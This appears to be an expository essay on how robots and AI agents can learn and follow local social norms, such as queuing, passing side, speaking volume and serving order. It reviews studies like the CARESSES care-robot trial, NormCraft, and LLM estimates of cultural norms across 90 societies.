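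### A robot that holds its owner's place

In September 2015, a robot waited outside Apple's store in Sydney for 27 hours so that a marketing manager, Lucy Kelly, could buy the new iPhone without missing work. The robot was an iPad on a remote-controlled scooter, according to *Aussie woman sends 'robot' to queue for new iPhone* (2015). Kelly's face appeared on the screen, and she chatted with the people around the robot and paid with a credit card attached to the scooter. She called the others in line "so fabulous", and the online magazine Inverse reported that nobody had yet expressed anger. *Shopping via telepresence makes for good PR; how long before it's mainstream?* (Savoie, 2015) describes a second case that week in Palo Alto, California.

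Neither case is good evidence that people would accept a robot in line. *How A Robot Queuing At The Apple Store Grabbed Global Media Attention* (Doyle, 2015) describes the Sydney robot as a campaign by Kelly's employer, a media agency. The Palo Alto shopper worked for the company behind her robot. Both women could also speak through their machines, so the people in line were dealing with a person on a screen rather than a robot whose owner was absent.

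If the owner isn't on the robot's screen, people could apply several human rules. One is the rule for holding a place, as in the overnight lines for football tickets in Melbourne. Only a minority of the people interviewed there considered holding a place permissible, and people who waited in shifts at least did some of the waiting themselves. A paid line-sitter is a closer match, because the customer does none of the waiting. *Not All Lines Are Skipped Equally*, an experimental study of line-sitting, cites a 2020 news report about people in New York who earned money by waiting in line for Covid-19 tests. People might also treat the robot like a bag left on the floor to save a place, and step past it.

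The best argument for letting a robot wait in line for its owner is that it delays the people behind it no more than the owner would, as long as it holds one place for one customer. Babel, Hock and colleagues add that cutting in front of the robot is essentially the same as cutting in front of its owner. On the other hand, people in a line earn their places by waiting, and the owner hasn't waited. Waiting in person also limits how many places anyone can take, whereas someone with ten robots could take ten. Savoie expected the practice to spread among busy people "with the financial means". Babel, Hock and colleagues suspect that people would be more willing to wait behind a robot shopping for a disabled owner than behind one of a rich owner's many robots.

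Their survey described several conflicts between people and robots to 86 participants, who gave the robot more priority when they could see that it represented a person. A sign saying "waiting for a customer" might therefore help a robot collecting medicine at a pharmacy, without revealing whose medicine it is. But the survey recorded what people said, and they may be less patient in a real line.

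Inverse asked in 2015 what would happen if someone cut in front of a robot, but no one seems to have run a version of Milgram's queue-cutting experiment that would answer the question. The Independent's *The science of queuing* lists "If someone cuts in front of you, give him hell" as one of the unwritten rules of waiting. People would probably object to a robot doing this, since participants in the elevator experiment disliked even a command.

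### What surveys of people can tell a robot designer

Surveys of human norms are most useful when the reason for a norm doesn't depend on who breaks it. A loud voice disturbs readers in a library whether it comes from a person or a robot, so a robot should keep quiet where people disapprove of talking. The same applies to blocking a doorway or cutting through a line of people.

The surveys are much less useful for deciding who should give way, because people may rank a robot below a person with the same errand. They can't provide exact distances, and the Argentinian answers suggest that even the order of countries may change when the newcomer is a robot. The surveys also don't show how people would react if a robot broke a norm, or whether a robot could hold a place for someone else.

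*Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2018) proposes a formal framework that suits this mixture. It separates an abstract norm from what the norm means for a particular kind of agent in a particular setting. "Wait your turn" could then apply to both people and robots, while a robot had its own rules about how far back to stop and whom to let go first. A designer can often take the abstract norm from surveys of people, but has to work out the robot's rules by testing the robot with people where it will operate.

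## Can one set of norms serve an agent everywhere?

One set of norms could govern much of a robot's conduct, such as keeping doorways clear and not cutting in line, but not all of it. A robot that speaks softly and keeps its distance will offend few people anywhere, though it will be somewhat less useful. But no robot can pass people on a side that suits both Germany and Japan, or serve customers in an order that suits both places where elders go first and places where people are served as they arrive. A shared core of rules with local settings handles these cases best, but it doesn't settle who chooses the settings or which local norms a robot should refuse to follow.

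### The case for a single set

The best argument for a single set has four premises:

1. People around the world rank everyday behaviors in much the same order, as the survey of 90 societies found.
2. A robot that keeps to behavior near the top of that ranking will therefore rarely offend anyone.
3. A company can test and audit one set of rules more easily than many.
4. One set treats everyone alike, while separate rules for each country encourage stereotypes.

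A single set of norms would require far fewer tests. A company that used the survey's 150 situated behaviors as a checklist would need 150 tests for one set, but 13,500 for a separate set in each of the 90 societies. A city official could also read one published set to learn what every robot on the street should do. The worry about stereotypes is reasonable too. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) warn in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that steering a model toward a broadly defined group can stereotype the people in it. People from one country also differ widely in strictness, so a robot that assumed every Greek was typical would often be wrong.

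The similar rankings are not enough to show that one set of norms can serve an agent everywhere, because countries that agree on the order can still disagree about what is acceptable, as Estonians and Greeks did over libraries. The surveys also left out queuing and which side to pass people on.

A single set of norms is easier to test, but a robot that follows it could pass every test and still keep to the wrong side in Japan. Adapting to a place carries much less risk of stereotyping than adapting to a person's nationality, because a robot that keeps left in Singapore does so for everyone.

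Universal rules are also hard to write. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, borrow the philosopher Michael Walzer's distinction between "thin" morality, which applies across cultures, and "thick" morality, which belongs to a particular community. They argue that people can't tell from inside their own culture which rules are thin and which are thick, because breaking either kind brings the same disapproval. Engineers in one country who tried to write rules for the whole world would therefore probably include some of their own customs. Surveys in many countries can catch some of these mistakes, but only for the behaviors they cover.

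### Three kinds of norm

Whether a single rule can work everywhere depends on the kind of norm. Norms of restraint limit how much of something people may do, such as how loudly they speak or how close they come. A robot that meets the strictest of these limits also meets every looser one. Suppose people accept a spoken "excuse me" from a robot at up to 45 decibels in one place, 55 in another and 70 in a noisy market. At 45 decibels the robot complies in all three, but nobody in the market hears it, so it can't get through. Similarly, a robot that always keeps the widest distance may freeze in a crowd. Restraint can also occasionally offend. A silent robot may seem rude in a shop where people greet each other at the door.

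Coordination conventions have no strict or lenient version. A robot that compromises by driving down the middle of a corridor is in everyone's way, and choosing a side at random is little better. Let q be the share of pedestrians who keep right and p the share of encounters in which the robot keeps right. The two head for the same side of the corridor when one keeps right and the other keeps left:

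chance of a conflict = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

If 90 percent of pedestrians keep right, a robot that always keeps right has a conflict in 10 percent of encounters, and one that always keeps left has a conflict in 90 percent. Where 90 percent keep left, these figures swap. A robot that chooses at random has a conflict half the time in both places. In most of these conflicts somebody steps aside and there is no collision, but a robot can avoid them only if it has information on which side local pedestrians keep to.

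Norms are opposed when communities hold contrary views and care about the difference, so a robot that obeys one norm breaks the other. Suppose a canteen robot brings one tray at a time to a counter where a 25-year-old arrived just before a 70-year-old. If it serves the younger customer first, it is disrespectful in a place where elders go first, and if it serves the older customer first, it lets someone jump the line in a place where arrival order decides. Many people who serve elders first regard it as a form of respect and wouldn't give it up just because others had, whereas people who keep left would lose nothing by keeping right if everyone else did.

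### Four designs compared

An engineer could give the robot one set of global defaults, such as speaking at a medium volume, keeping right and serving people in order of arrival. The engineer could instead have it follow the strictest rule found anywhere, look up its rules in a table by country, or combine a shared core of rules with settings that someone adjusts for each place.

| Design | Speaking volume | Passing side | Serving order | Main drawback |
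|---|---|---|---|---|
| One global default | Too loud in some places, too soft in others | Wrong wherever people keep left | Wrong where elders go first | People have to adapt to the robot |
| Strictest common rule | Acceptable but often inaudible | No side is stricter, so the robot stops | No order satisfies everyone | The robot often fails at its task |
| Table by country | Right only for a typical setting | Right in most places | Right where the whole country agrees | Little data, and none on local differences |
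| Shared core with local adjustment | Set for each building | Set for each place | Set for each place, within limits | Someone has to choose and test the settings |

A global default saves the company work because other people do the adapting. *Alignment Debt* (2025), which concerns the use of AI in Africa, defines "alignment debt" as the extra work users do when a globally deployed system does not fit local conditions. With robots, bystanders who never chose to use the system do some of this work too.

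Having an agent follow the strictest common rule everywhere resembles how companies design many chatbots. Leibo and colleagues note that if a system can't tell a quiet library from a busy casino, its designers have to choose defaults bland enough for the least forgiving setting. An earlier and longer paper, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024), predicts that a single standard for all situations would produce a "lowest common denominator" model that pleases nobody. The problem is more serious for robots than for chatbots, which would only be dull, because a robot that takes every precaution may block the corridor.

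A robot can use a table of norms by country to decide which side to pass people on, since that usually matches the traffic rules. Such a table is unreliable for most other norms, because national survey ratings are based on few answers and norms also vary within a country.

The shared core is close to what Leibo and colleagues propose in the 2024 paper. The provider of a general model would be responsible for fundamental safety, ethical and legal safeguards, and communities and developers would adapt copies of the model to their own sense of what is appropriate. For a robot, the core might include keeping exits clear, letting someone with a walking frame through, and waiting its turn. The local settings would cover volume, which side to pass on, and what counts as its turn.

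This is the only one of the four designs that can get all three examples right, but it is hard to test. Five settings with three values each give 243 combinations, more than the 90 versions that a table for every surveyed society would require. Testing each setting separately would not be enough, because settings can weaken each other, as they did in the *SoGuDiff* system. An operator could limit the work by offering only a few combinations, each tested as a whole.

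### Visitors and mixed crowds

In an international airport, people with different norms share the same hall. A robot there should keep to the side people walk on locally. Visitors have to learn that side anyway to get past everyone else, and a robot that changed sides to suit each traveler would be unpredictable to all of them.

It would also have to guess where people come from. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge in the 2024 paper that people use age, gender and race to judge what is appropriate. They call this information sensitive because models easily learn to discriminate when they use it, and they recommend relying first on public information and on what the system is for. A robot usually has data on which building it is in, and that is a better guide to appropriate conduct than a stranger's face.

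Volume does allow a compromise, but someone has to decide how much weight to give the person who minds most. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of formulas for combining the ratings of a group of n people:

w = [(1/n) Σ jᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

Here jᵢ is one person's rating and α sets how much inequality matters. When α is 0, w is the ordinary average. As α grows, w approaches the rating of the least satisfied person. A separate formula applies when α is exactly 1. Suppose nine of ten people in a lobby rate a loud announcement at 8 and the tenth, who has a migraine, rates it at 1, while all ten rate a quiet announcement at 6. The loud announcement has the higher average, 7.3 to 6, but the quiet one is better, 6 to 1, if only the least satisfied person counts. The strictest common rule amounts to always using the highest α. That seems sensible when keeping quiet does little harm, but not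 when the announcement is about a fire.

A robot can adjust its distance to each person instead of each nationality. Flögel, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Socially Integrated Navigation*, trained a simulated robot among simulated people, each with a preferred distance that the robot couldn't see. The robot lost points for coming too close to someone nearby or moving at a different speed from them, and gained points for progress toward its goal. To score well, it had to infer from people's movements how much room each of them wanted. It navigated better and disturbed others less than a robot with fixed social behavior. Real people may be harder to read. For example, a wheelchair user in a narrow aisle can't step back, and the robot might wrongly infer that the distance is fine.

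No adjustment of this kind settles who should be served first, because two customers can sincerely expect different rules. The robot can at least display the rule it follows, such as "served in order of arrival". Some visitors will still dislike the rule, but they can see that the robot isn't slighting them.

### Whose norms should count?

Research on pluralistic alignment concerns how an AI system can serve people whose values differ. Sorensen and colleagues, who wrote mainly about language models, define three forms of pluralism. An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views the public considers acceptable at a given time. A steerably pluralistic model reflects a specified perspective, such as that of a culture. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as the people it represents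 would give it.

Sorensen and colleagues say that these definitions can also apply to actions, but some of them are impractical for an agent with a body. A robot can describe passing a person on the left or the right, but it has to choose one side when it moves. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) criticizes the framework for assuming that users see the whole range of a model's responses. This criticism applies even more strongly to robots, since a pedestrian in a corridor encounters only one movement.

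Distributional pluralism would cause more conflicts in passing. If 90 percent of pedestrians keep right and the robot copies them by keeping right 90 percent of the time, the formula above gives a conflict in 18 percent of encounters, compared with 10 percent if it always keeps right. Sorensen and colleagues suggest using distributional pluralism to model what drivers on a road might do. It suits prediction better, because a robot needs to know that one pedestrian in ten keeps left even though it should always keep right itself.

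Steerable pluralism fits local settings well, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes aligning models with particular cultures as one popular use of the approach. Someone still has to decide whose perspective to use. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between the judgments of the whole population, a country or region, and a subgroup. For a hospital robot, the relevant people are the patients, visitors and staff who use the corridors, and they may not match any of these groups.

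Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to making preferences the target of alignment because preferences change, depend on other people's influence, and are hard to compare between people. They argue that a system should follow the norms appropriate to its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those norms. A self-driving car, for example, should follow the rules of the road. An agent then has to learn a limited set of constraints instead of everyone's preferences. A role still leaves some questions open. An engineer could tell a cleaning robot to behave like a human janitor, but janitors in Germany and Japan keep to different sides of a corridor.

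People may also fail to agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that this matters little when a system barely affects outsiders, because each group can then run its own system. A family could set the manners of its household robot this way, but a sidewalk robot affects everyone who passes. When a system does affect outsiders, they suggest using norms that people would agree to if they negotiated.

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to estimate such agreements. It measures the value of an agreement by the Nash product, which multiplies what each person gains compared with having no agreement. The table applies this to the two canteen customers, using invented gains that account for any offense they take.

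| Local custom | Who goes first | Younger customer's gain | Older customer's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival order | Younger | 6 | 5 | 30 |
| Arrival order | Older | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Elders first | Younger | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Elders first | Older | 5 | 6 | 30 |

The same calculation favors arrival order in one place and age in the other, because the gains depend on local custom. Even if a defender of a single standard replaced universal rules with a universal method for finding local ones, the robot would still have to know the custom first.

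In Levine and colleagues' framework, an agent picks the method whose expected benefit most exceeds the effort it requires. For an ordinary lunch, following a stored rule takes little effort and is good enough. Simulating what everyone would agree to takes more effort, but may be worthwhile if a customer with diabetes says she needs to eat immediately.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, reply that people with bad values can reach bad agreements. The canteen example supports them, because if men in some town take great offense at waiting behind women, the Nash product puts the men first. Kazeev and Phan would instead set four requirements that no local preference can override: competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Differences in conventions and legitimate tradeoffs are acceptable if those requirements are met. The side a robot passes people on and its volume are clearly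 conventions. Serving men first is harder to classify, because equal treatment is not one of the four requirements, although Kazeev and Phan do value laws that apply to everyone impersonally.

Leibo and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a neutral minimum set of norms. In their 2024 paper, they argue that societies hold together without shared values because they have ways of managing conflict, such as courts, conventions and norms. In their account, sanctions keep norms in place, and many norms are arbitrary. They want many AI systems that different communities adapt, rather than one that represents everybody, and they want authority divided among users, developers, platforms and regulators.

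They argue partly that people can choose the system that suits them, though they acknowledge that switching between communities may be difficult. This argument works better for chatbots than for robots, because a pedestrian can't choose which delivery robot comes down the street. Cities and building owners would have to choose for pedestrians, whose say in the rules would depend on how those cities and owners consult them.

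### When should a robot decline a local norm?

Surveys and cameras can show that a norm exists, but not that a robot should follow it. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) warns that norms may encode exclusion, domination or harm, and urges designers to distinguish describing a pattern from endorsing it. The problem is most serious when a norm gives some groups less space, worse service or less deference.

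A robot could pick up such a norm without anyone intending it. Hurtado, Londoño and Valada (2021), in *From Learning to Relearning*, argue that robots trained to imitate people's movements can reproduce and amplify discrimination. If pedestrians in the training videos step aside for some groups but not others, the robot may learn to do the same. A learning algorithm may also rely on features linked to race, age or gender because they make its task easier. Unequal treatment can arise even without such a norm. Hurtado and colleagues cite a study in which object detectors used in self-driving cars made more errors with darker-skinned pedestrians.

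Favors are another example. Leibo and colleagues cite research showing that women are more likely than men to volunteer for thankless tasks and to be asked to do them. A stuck robot that had learned whom people usually ask for help might therefore ask women more often than men, and most bystanders might see nothing odd about it.

Hurtado and colleagues propose that robots first learn social conventions and then "relearn" during operation. A mechanism would detect systematic bias in the robots' decisions and update the model. The researchers also want relearning to help robots adapt to new cultures. These aims can conflict, because a robot that adapts to a new town may learn local prejudices along with local manners. Someone has to decide in advance which differences the robot should learn and which it should correct as bias.

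Hurtado and colleagues note that some bias is positive, and leaving extra room for a person with a walking frame would be an example. An operator could check for harmful differences in treatment by comparing how much room the robot leaves for different groups in similar corridors. If it left 1.1 meters for one group and 0.8 for another, the operator would need an explanation. But to make the comparison, the operator would have to record traits that Leibo and colleagues call sensitive.

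The argument from equal treatment is that everyone in a public place has the same claim to space and service, whatever the majority thinks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that many social norms are oppressive. They also warn that a system trained on majority judgments can harm minorities if most of the people who supplied them are insensitive to a form of discrimination. One of their remedies is to give more weight to the people the harm affects most.

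The argument from local self-rule is that a foreign company has no mandate to reform a town's manners and may misunderstand them. *Societal and technological progress*, a 2025 paper by Leibo and colleagues, warns that imposing a single vision of the right values risks becoming coercive. In a comment on the paper's forum version, a reader objected that some practices are moral atrocities, which people should oppose even if a community considers them essential. Serving someone last is far less serious, but self-rule is also a weak defense of that custom if the people who have to wait had no say in it.

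Law settles some cases. Equality laws in many countries forbid businesses to serve people worse because of their race or sex, and operators there must comply whatever the local custom is. Kazeev and Phan would also have AI refuse to help with bribes even where people consider them normal, which would stop a robot from paying an official to move it up a line. But a law can fail to cover who steps aside on a sidewalk, or can itself discriminate. Kazeev and Phan treat refusal as the fallback when a system can't meet all its constraints. That works for a chatbot, but a robot that refuses to move can still block people's way, so its operator may have to decide before deployment not to offer the service there.

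Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favor the idea that rules should be justifiable to each person on grounds nobody could reasonably reject, which offers a reasonable test. Serving elders first passes fairly easily, because most people who wait when young will benefit later. Serving men first fails because the women who wait will never get their turn at the front, so the robot should decline that norm and use arrival order.

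Some cases are less clear. In a town where men keep farther away from women they don't know, a robot that did the same would give women more space but might also offer them less help. It could instead offer everyone the same service and let each customer choose the distance.

The operator should make such decisions before deployment, because a robot that judged customs on the spot would be unpredictable. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that a system identify the claims it excludes, state the constraint that rules them out, and record whether a policy, an expert authority or a human made the decision. Canteen staff could then explain to an offended customer why the robot ignored the custom.

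### Fleets that change or freeze local manners

A software update can change how thousands of robots behave on the same day, whereas a rude courier affects only one street. A fleet with a global default could make manners more similar across countries, while one that copied local norms could prolong them after people had begun to abandon them.

The evidence that AI makes norms more uniform comes from text. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026), a study of online advice, concludes that AI assistants apply the same style of judgment across settings and make local styles less distinct. Sorensen and colleagues compared language models' answers to survey questions with those of people in Japan, the United States and Germany, using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions of answers are identical. After alignment training, the distance for the 13-billion-parameter version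 of LLaMA2 rose from 0.40 to 0.55 for Japan, from 0.37 to 0.53 for the United States, and from 0.39 to 0.55 for Germany. The model moved away from all three countries by about the same amount, so the training had not simply made it more American. Its answers had become less varied, while people's answers differ widely. The model dates from 2023, and a robot's movements may not show the same effect.

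Robots that run the same software also make the same mistakes. Sorensen and colleagues cite research showing that unfairness increases when many decision makers rely on the same algorithm. If all the robots in a town used the same detector, and it often failed to notice a particular person, that person would have trouble with every one of them.

Robots could entrench norms because precedent sustains conventions, as Leibo and colleagues explain in the 2024 paper. Norms can change quickly, as those about smoking in public did, and some people break them deliberately to weaken them, as Rosa Parks did. A robot trained on videos from before such a change would keep following the old norm, adding another precedent for it each time. Leibo and colleagues also consider it possible, but not always desirable, for people to learn norms from AI systems. If a canteen robot always served in order of arrival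 in a town where elders go first, children there might come to see that as normal. Nobody seems to have measured whether robots have such effects.

Local settings make manners less likely to become the same everywhere, but they can entrench norms further if nobody updates them. Leibo and colleagues suggest disclosing which norms designers have built in and which community's norms a system follows. An operator could publish its settings for each place and the date of the next review, so that people who share the sidewalk with its robots know what to object to and when.

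## What can an agent know about local norms before it acts?

Before it acts, an agent can know a good deal about what people accept almost everywhere, but much less about how places differ. It can draw on its location, posted rules, a cultural profile written by experts, a database of norms, or what a language model learned in training. Language models now come closer to Americans' average ratings of everyday behavior than almost any individual American's ratings do. But when researchers asked for estimates for 90 societies, the models understated the differences between them and often misjudged which were stricter.

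### Location and posted rules

Location is the easiest clue to get. A robot can use a satellite fix to identify the country and therefore, in most places, the side people pass on. Most other norms depend more on the type of room than on the country, and a map of the building can show the room type. A vision-language model can also read signs such as "Quiet please" or "Wait behind the line".

Signs cover few norms, though. Owners tend to put one up where visitors keep breaking a rule or couldn't guess it, so they rarely post one against walking between a couple and their luggage. Owners also write signs for human readers. If a sign in a waiting room bans phone calls, a robot still has to work out whether it may announce a delivery there, which depends on the reason for the ban.

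### Cultural profiles in the CARESSES project

CARESSES, a joint European and Japanese project that began in 2017, gave care robots for older people a hand-built cultural profile. *Paving the Way for Culturally Competent Robots* (Bruno, Chong and colleagues, 2017) proposed that experts in transcultural nursing, which studies how culture affects care, write down what people from a given culture were likely to expect. The robot would treat these expectations as hints and revise them by talking to the person.

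Bruno, Recchiuto and colleagues (2019), in *Knowledge Representation for Culturally Competent Personal Robots*, contrast this with two older approaches. "Top-down" designs start from national scores, such as how individualist a country is, but it is hard to turn a score into a rule about how to behave when a friend invites you to dinner. "Bottom-up" designs learn each person's preferences from scratch, which takes a long time. CARESSES combined the two by storing three layers of knowledge:

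1. General concepts, such as the fact that greetings differ between cultures.
2. Information about a particular culture, such as that many older people in India find it offensive when someone uses their first name.
3. Facts about the individual, such as where in the house she prays.

If the robot has stored relevant information about the person, it uses that. Otherwise, it makes an "educated guess" from the cultural layer and asks the person to confirm it. A Bayesian network, which links the probabilities of related facts, then uses each answer to update the robot's guesses about related topics.

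The 2017 paper by Bruno and colleagues illustrates the process with scripts by nursing experts. In one of them, a robot meets Mrs. Christou, a 75-year-old Greek Cypriot who moved to the UK at 20. Its profile suggests that she expects respect for her age, so it asks whether she would prefer to be called "Kyria Maria" (*kyria* is Greek for "Mrs."). She says yes, which confirms the guess in her case.

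### What the CARESSES trial found

*The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021) tested the system in eight care homes in England and one in Japan. Of the 33 residents who completed the trial, 15 identified as English, 15 as Indian and three as Japanese. Some received a Pepper robot for six sessions of up to three hours over two weeks.

One version of the robot had a profile of the resident's culture. With an English resident, it might wave and bring up football or the Second World War. The other version had only a small, generic set of topics, so it might bow to the same resident and ask about sumo wrestling. Both versions remembered the resident's answers, but only the one with a profile used them to infer other interests. If an English resident said he liked sumo, for example, it would infer that he might enjoy other aspects of Japanese culture.

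The table shows average scores for emotional wellbeing (0 to 100) and residents' average ratings of the robot's cultural competence (0 to 28).

| Group | Residents | Wellbeing before | Wellbeing after | Competence after one week | Competence after two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot with a cultural profile | 12 | 83.0 | 89.3 | 20.8 | 22.4 |
| Robot without a profile | 11 | 74.2 | 74.9 | 19.5 | 21.3 |
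| No robot | 10 | 82.8 | 67.6 | – | – |

Changes in wellbeing were significantly better among residents whose robot had a profile than among those with no robot. But most of the difference came from the 15-point drop in the group without a robot, and Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that some of those residents may have been disappointed not to get one. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of the other 11 health measures.

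The trial provides little support for the profile itself. The researchers reported no significant difference between the two versions of the robot, and residents found them almost equally competent. Remembering what a resident said may have mattered more than starting with a good guess, though a trial this small could easily have missed a benefit from the profile. It also tested only conversation and gestures, because the robot stayed in one spot during each session and turned to face the resident.

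### Databases of norms

The CARESSES experts wrote profiles for three cultures, but writing one for every country and situation would take far too long. Norm databases are meant to cover more. *NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two. NormBank (2023) records norms together with the social setting, the roles of the people involved and the cultural context. CultureBank (2024) collects online communities' descriptions of customs.

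An entry in the style of NormBank might give the setting as a pharmacy, the role as a customer, the behavior as standing right behind the person at the counter, and the judgment as inappropriate. An entry in the style of CultureBank might say that people in a certain country take off their shoes at the door. Online descriptions probably favor customs that surprise newcomers over those nobody thinks to mention.

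A robot with a database of norms still has to work out which entries apply. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a small language model and SafeWorld, a set of 483 questions for which the relevant cultural norms are known. Without retrieved norms, 52 percent of the model's answers reflected a relevant norm. When the researchers gave the model the three closest matches from a collection of 2,016 norm statements, the figure fell to 51 or 49 percent, depending on the search method. On questions from CultureBank, it fell from 81 percent to 45 or 50. Retrieved norms have also barely helped a robot planner.

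### NormCraft

NormCraft, which Zhang and colleagues presented in November 2026, writes norms for each situation instead of looking them up. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to turn 610 norms from 124 countries and regions into 1,290 training examples. In each example, a person is about to act, has followed the norm, or has broken it. The norm generator, a 9-billion-parameter model, learned to state the underlying norm in all three cases.

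When a user asks a question, the generator writes down the norms that apply. A second model, which needs no extra training, then uses these norms to answer. When a user asked for sunscreen advice, for instance, the norms led the second model to add suggestions about culturally appropriate clothing.

The table shows results on SafeWorld with a 4-billion-parameter answering model. Coverage is the percentage of answers that contain at least one relevant norm. Faithfulness is the average percentage of an answer's claims about norms that match the reference. An AI judge scored the answers to all 483 questions, and two people scored a sample of 50.

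| Method | Coverage, AI judge | Faithfulness, AI judge | Coverage, people | Faithfulness, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering directly | 52.4 | 31.7 | 51.0 | 27.5 |
| Answering model trained on the same scenarios | 58.8 | 39.1 | 55.0 | 36.5 |
| Untrained generator, shown three examples | 74.1 | 49.3 | 75.0 | 47.6 |
| NormCraft | 76.8 | 53.2 | 73.0 | 45.8 |

Writing the norms down first helped a lot, but specially training the generator added little. The human judges scored the untrained generator slightly higher than the trained one, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Some of the gain may come simply from a larger model helping a smaller one. When the small model reasoned through the question by itself before answering, coverage reached only 57.6 percent.

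NormCraft improved the SafeWorld answers of all 14 models tested, and the smallest models gained most. Larger models may need it less. A 27-billion-parameter model scored 99.3 percent by itself and 98.9 percent with NormCraft on a multiple-choice test that follows the school curriculum, from *Measuring Social Norms of Large Language Models* by Yuan, Tang and colleagues.

These tests evaluated written answers, and a robot would have further requirements. NormCraft doesn't assign confidence levels to norms and has no way to resolve conflicts between them. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how long the extra step takes, which matters if someone is walking toward the robot.

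### Predicting what Americans find appropriate

NormCraft depends on what its models learned in training, which researchers can test by comparing a model's estimates with people's ratings. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked four models to estimate the average rating of each of the 555 combinations of behavior and situation in the 2023 American survey, using the survey's scale of 0 to 9. They then checked whether each model's estimates were closer to the averages than each participant's own ratings were.

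| Model | Average error | Participants with a larger error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% |

The comparison favors the models, because they estimated an average while the participants gave their own opinions. A person can know that most people accept eating on a bus and still dislike it. Strimling and colleagues reply that such ratings mostly reflect what society expects rather than personal preferences. A later study, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, avoided this problem by having 320 people estimate the American averages. The six models it tested were still clearly more accurate than the average person.

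The models make similar mistakes. In the 2025 study, all four rated mumbling at the movies at least two points too low. Mumbling is the least disturbing way to talk in a movie theater, even though it sounds bad in general. Three of the four also rated reading in church too low, perhaps because they did not account for people reading hymns and prayers there. Agreement among several models is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. In the later study, people made larger errors than the models, but their errors varied, so averaging their estimates canceled out many of them. Combining people's estimates with the models' worked better than using either alone. A robot's operator could do something similar by asking a dozen people who work in the building.

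### Why matching an average is not local knowledge

People in different countries rank behaviors in much the same order, so a model could give the same worldwide averages for every country and still look accurate in each one. It would correctly rate talking in a park as more acceptable than cursing at a funeral, but it would contain no information about how Greece differs from Estonia. To test for local knowledge, researchers have to take one behavior in one situation and check whether a model correctly predicts which societies accept it more.

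Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) made both comparisons in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, using the survey of 90 societies. They asked four models to estimate a named society's average rating for each of the 150 situated behaviors. In the table, the first correlation is across behaviors within a society, and the second is across societies for a single situated behavior. The spread is the variation between societies in the models' estimates, as a percentage of the variation in the survey.

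| Model | Correlation within a society | Correlation between societies | Spread between societies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.33 | 47% |

The models ranked behaviors well but were poor at telling societies apart. Survey noise explains only a little of this weakness, because correcting for noise in both the survey and the models' answers raised the correlations between societies to just 0.26 to 0.40. The participants were mostly students, but asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely helped. All four models were available by April 2026, and newer ones may do better.

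Accuracy also depended on the behavior. For GPT-5, the correlation between societies was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.12 for using a mobile phone and 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more explicitly about cultural differences in vulgar behavior, so the training data contains more information about them. This pattern is unfortunate for robots, which need to follow norms about talking more than norms about kissing or flirting.

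The models' estimates were also too strict, on average 0.19 to 0.64 points below the survey ratings on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) reports a similar bias in open-source models, which rated situations as more wrong than people did and predicted more anger and disgust from observers. A robot that relied on such estimates might stay silent where nobody would mind it speaking.

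### Which countries do models get wrong?

Models made the largest errors for African societies. Depending on the model, correlations within a society averaged 0.86 to 0.91 in the West, 0.81 to 0.86 in Asia and 0.76 to 0.79 in Africa. Correlations in Latin America were close to those in the West. UMass Amherst (2026) similarly reports that GPT-4o estimated moral concerns more accurately for Western nations.

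Errors were also smaller in more developed countries, where norms tend to be closer to the worldwide average, so a model can be more accurate there without having more local knowledge. When Eriksson and colleagues adjusted for this closeness and for the spread of each society's ratings, most of the advantage disappeared. They also measured how much of each society's departure from the worldwide average the models reproduced. By that measure the models did best in Asia, at 26 to 44 percent, compared with 18 to 29 percent in the West and 18 to 33 percent in Africa.

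An operator can't assume that a model that estimates norms well in the United States, as GPT-5 did, will do so in every country. GPT-5's estimates were closer to the local average than those of 94 percent of respondents in the society where it did best, but only 5 percent in the society where it did worst.

When the prompt doesn't name a country, a model defaults to a particular set of norms. Three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's answers were closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second. These default answers were not especially close to what Americans had said in the survey, so they reflect the models' estimates of American norms more than the norms Americans reported.

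Asking the models in the local language helped slightly, raising the correlations between societies by 0.04 to 0.12 in a test of 16 societies. But none of the models, asked in either English or Arabic, reproduced the differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where participants had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. The models were also poor at estimating how norms had changed since the early 2000s. When the researchers left out headphones, only Gemini 3.1 Pro did clearly better than chance at estimating which behaviors had become more or less acceptable.

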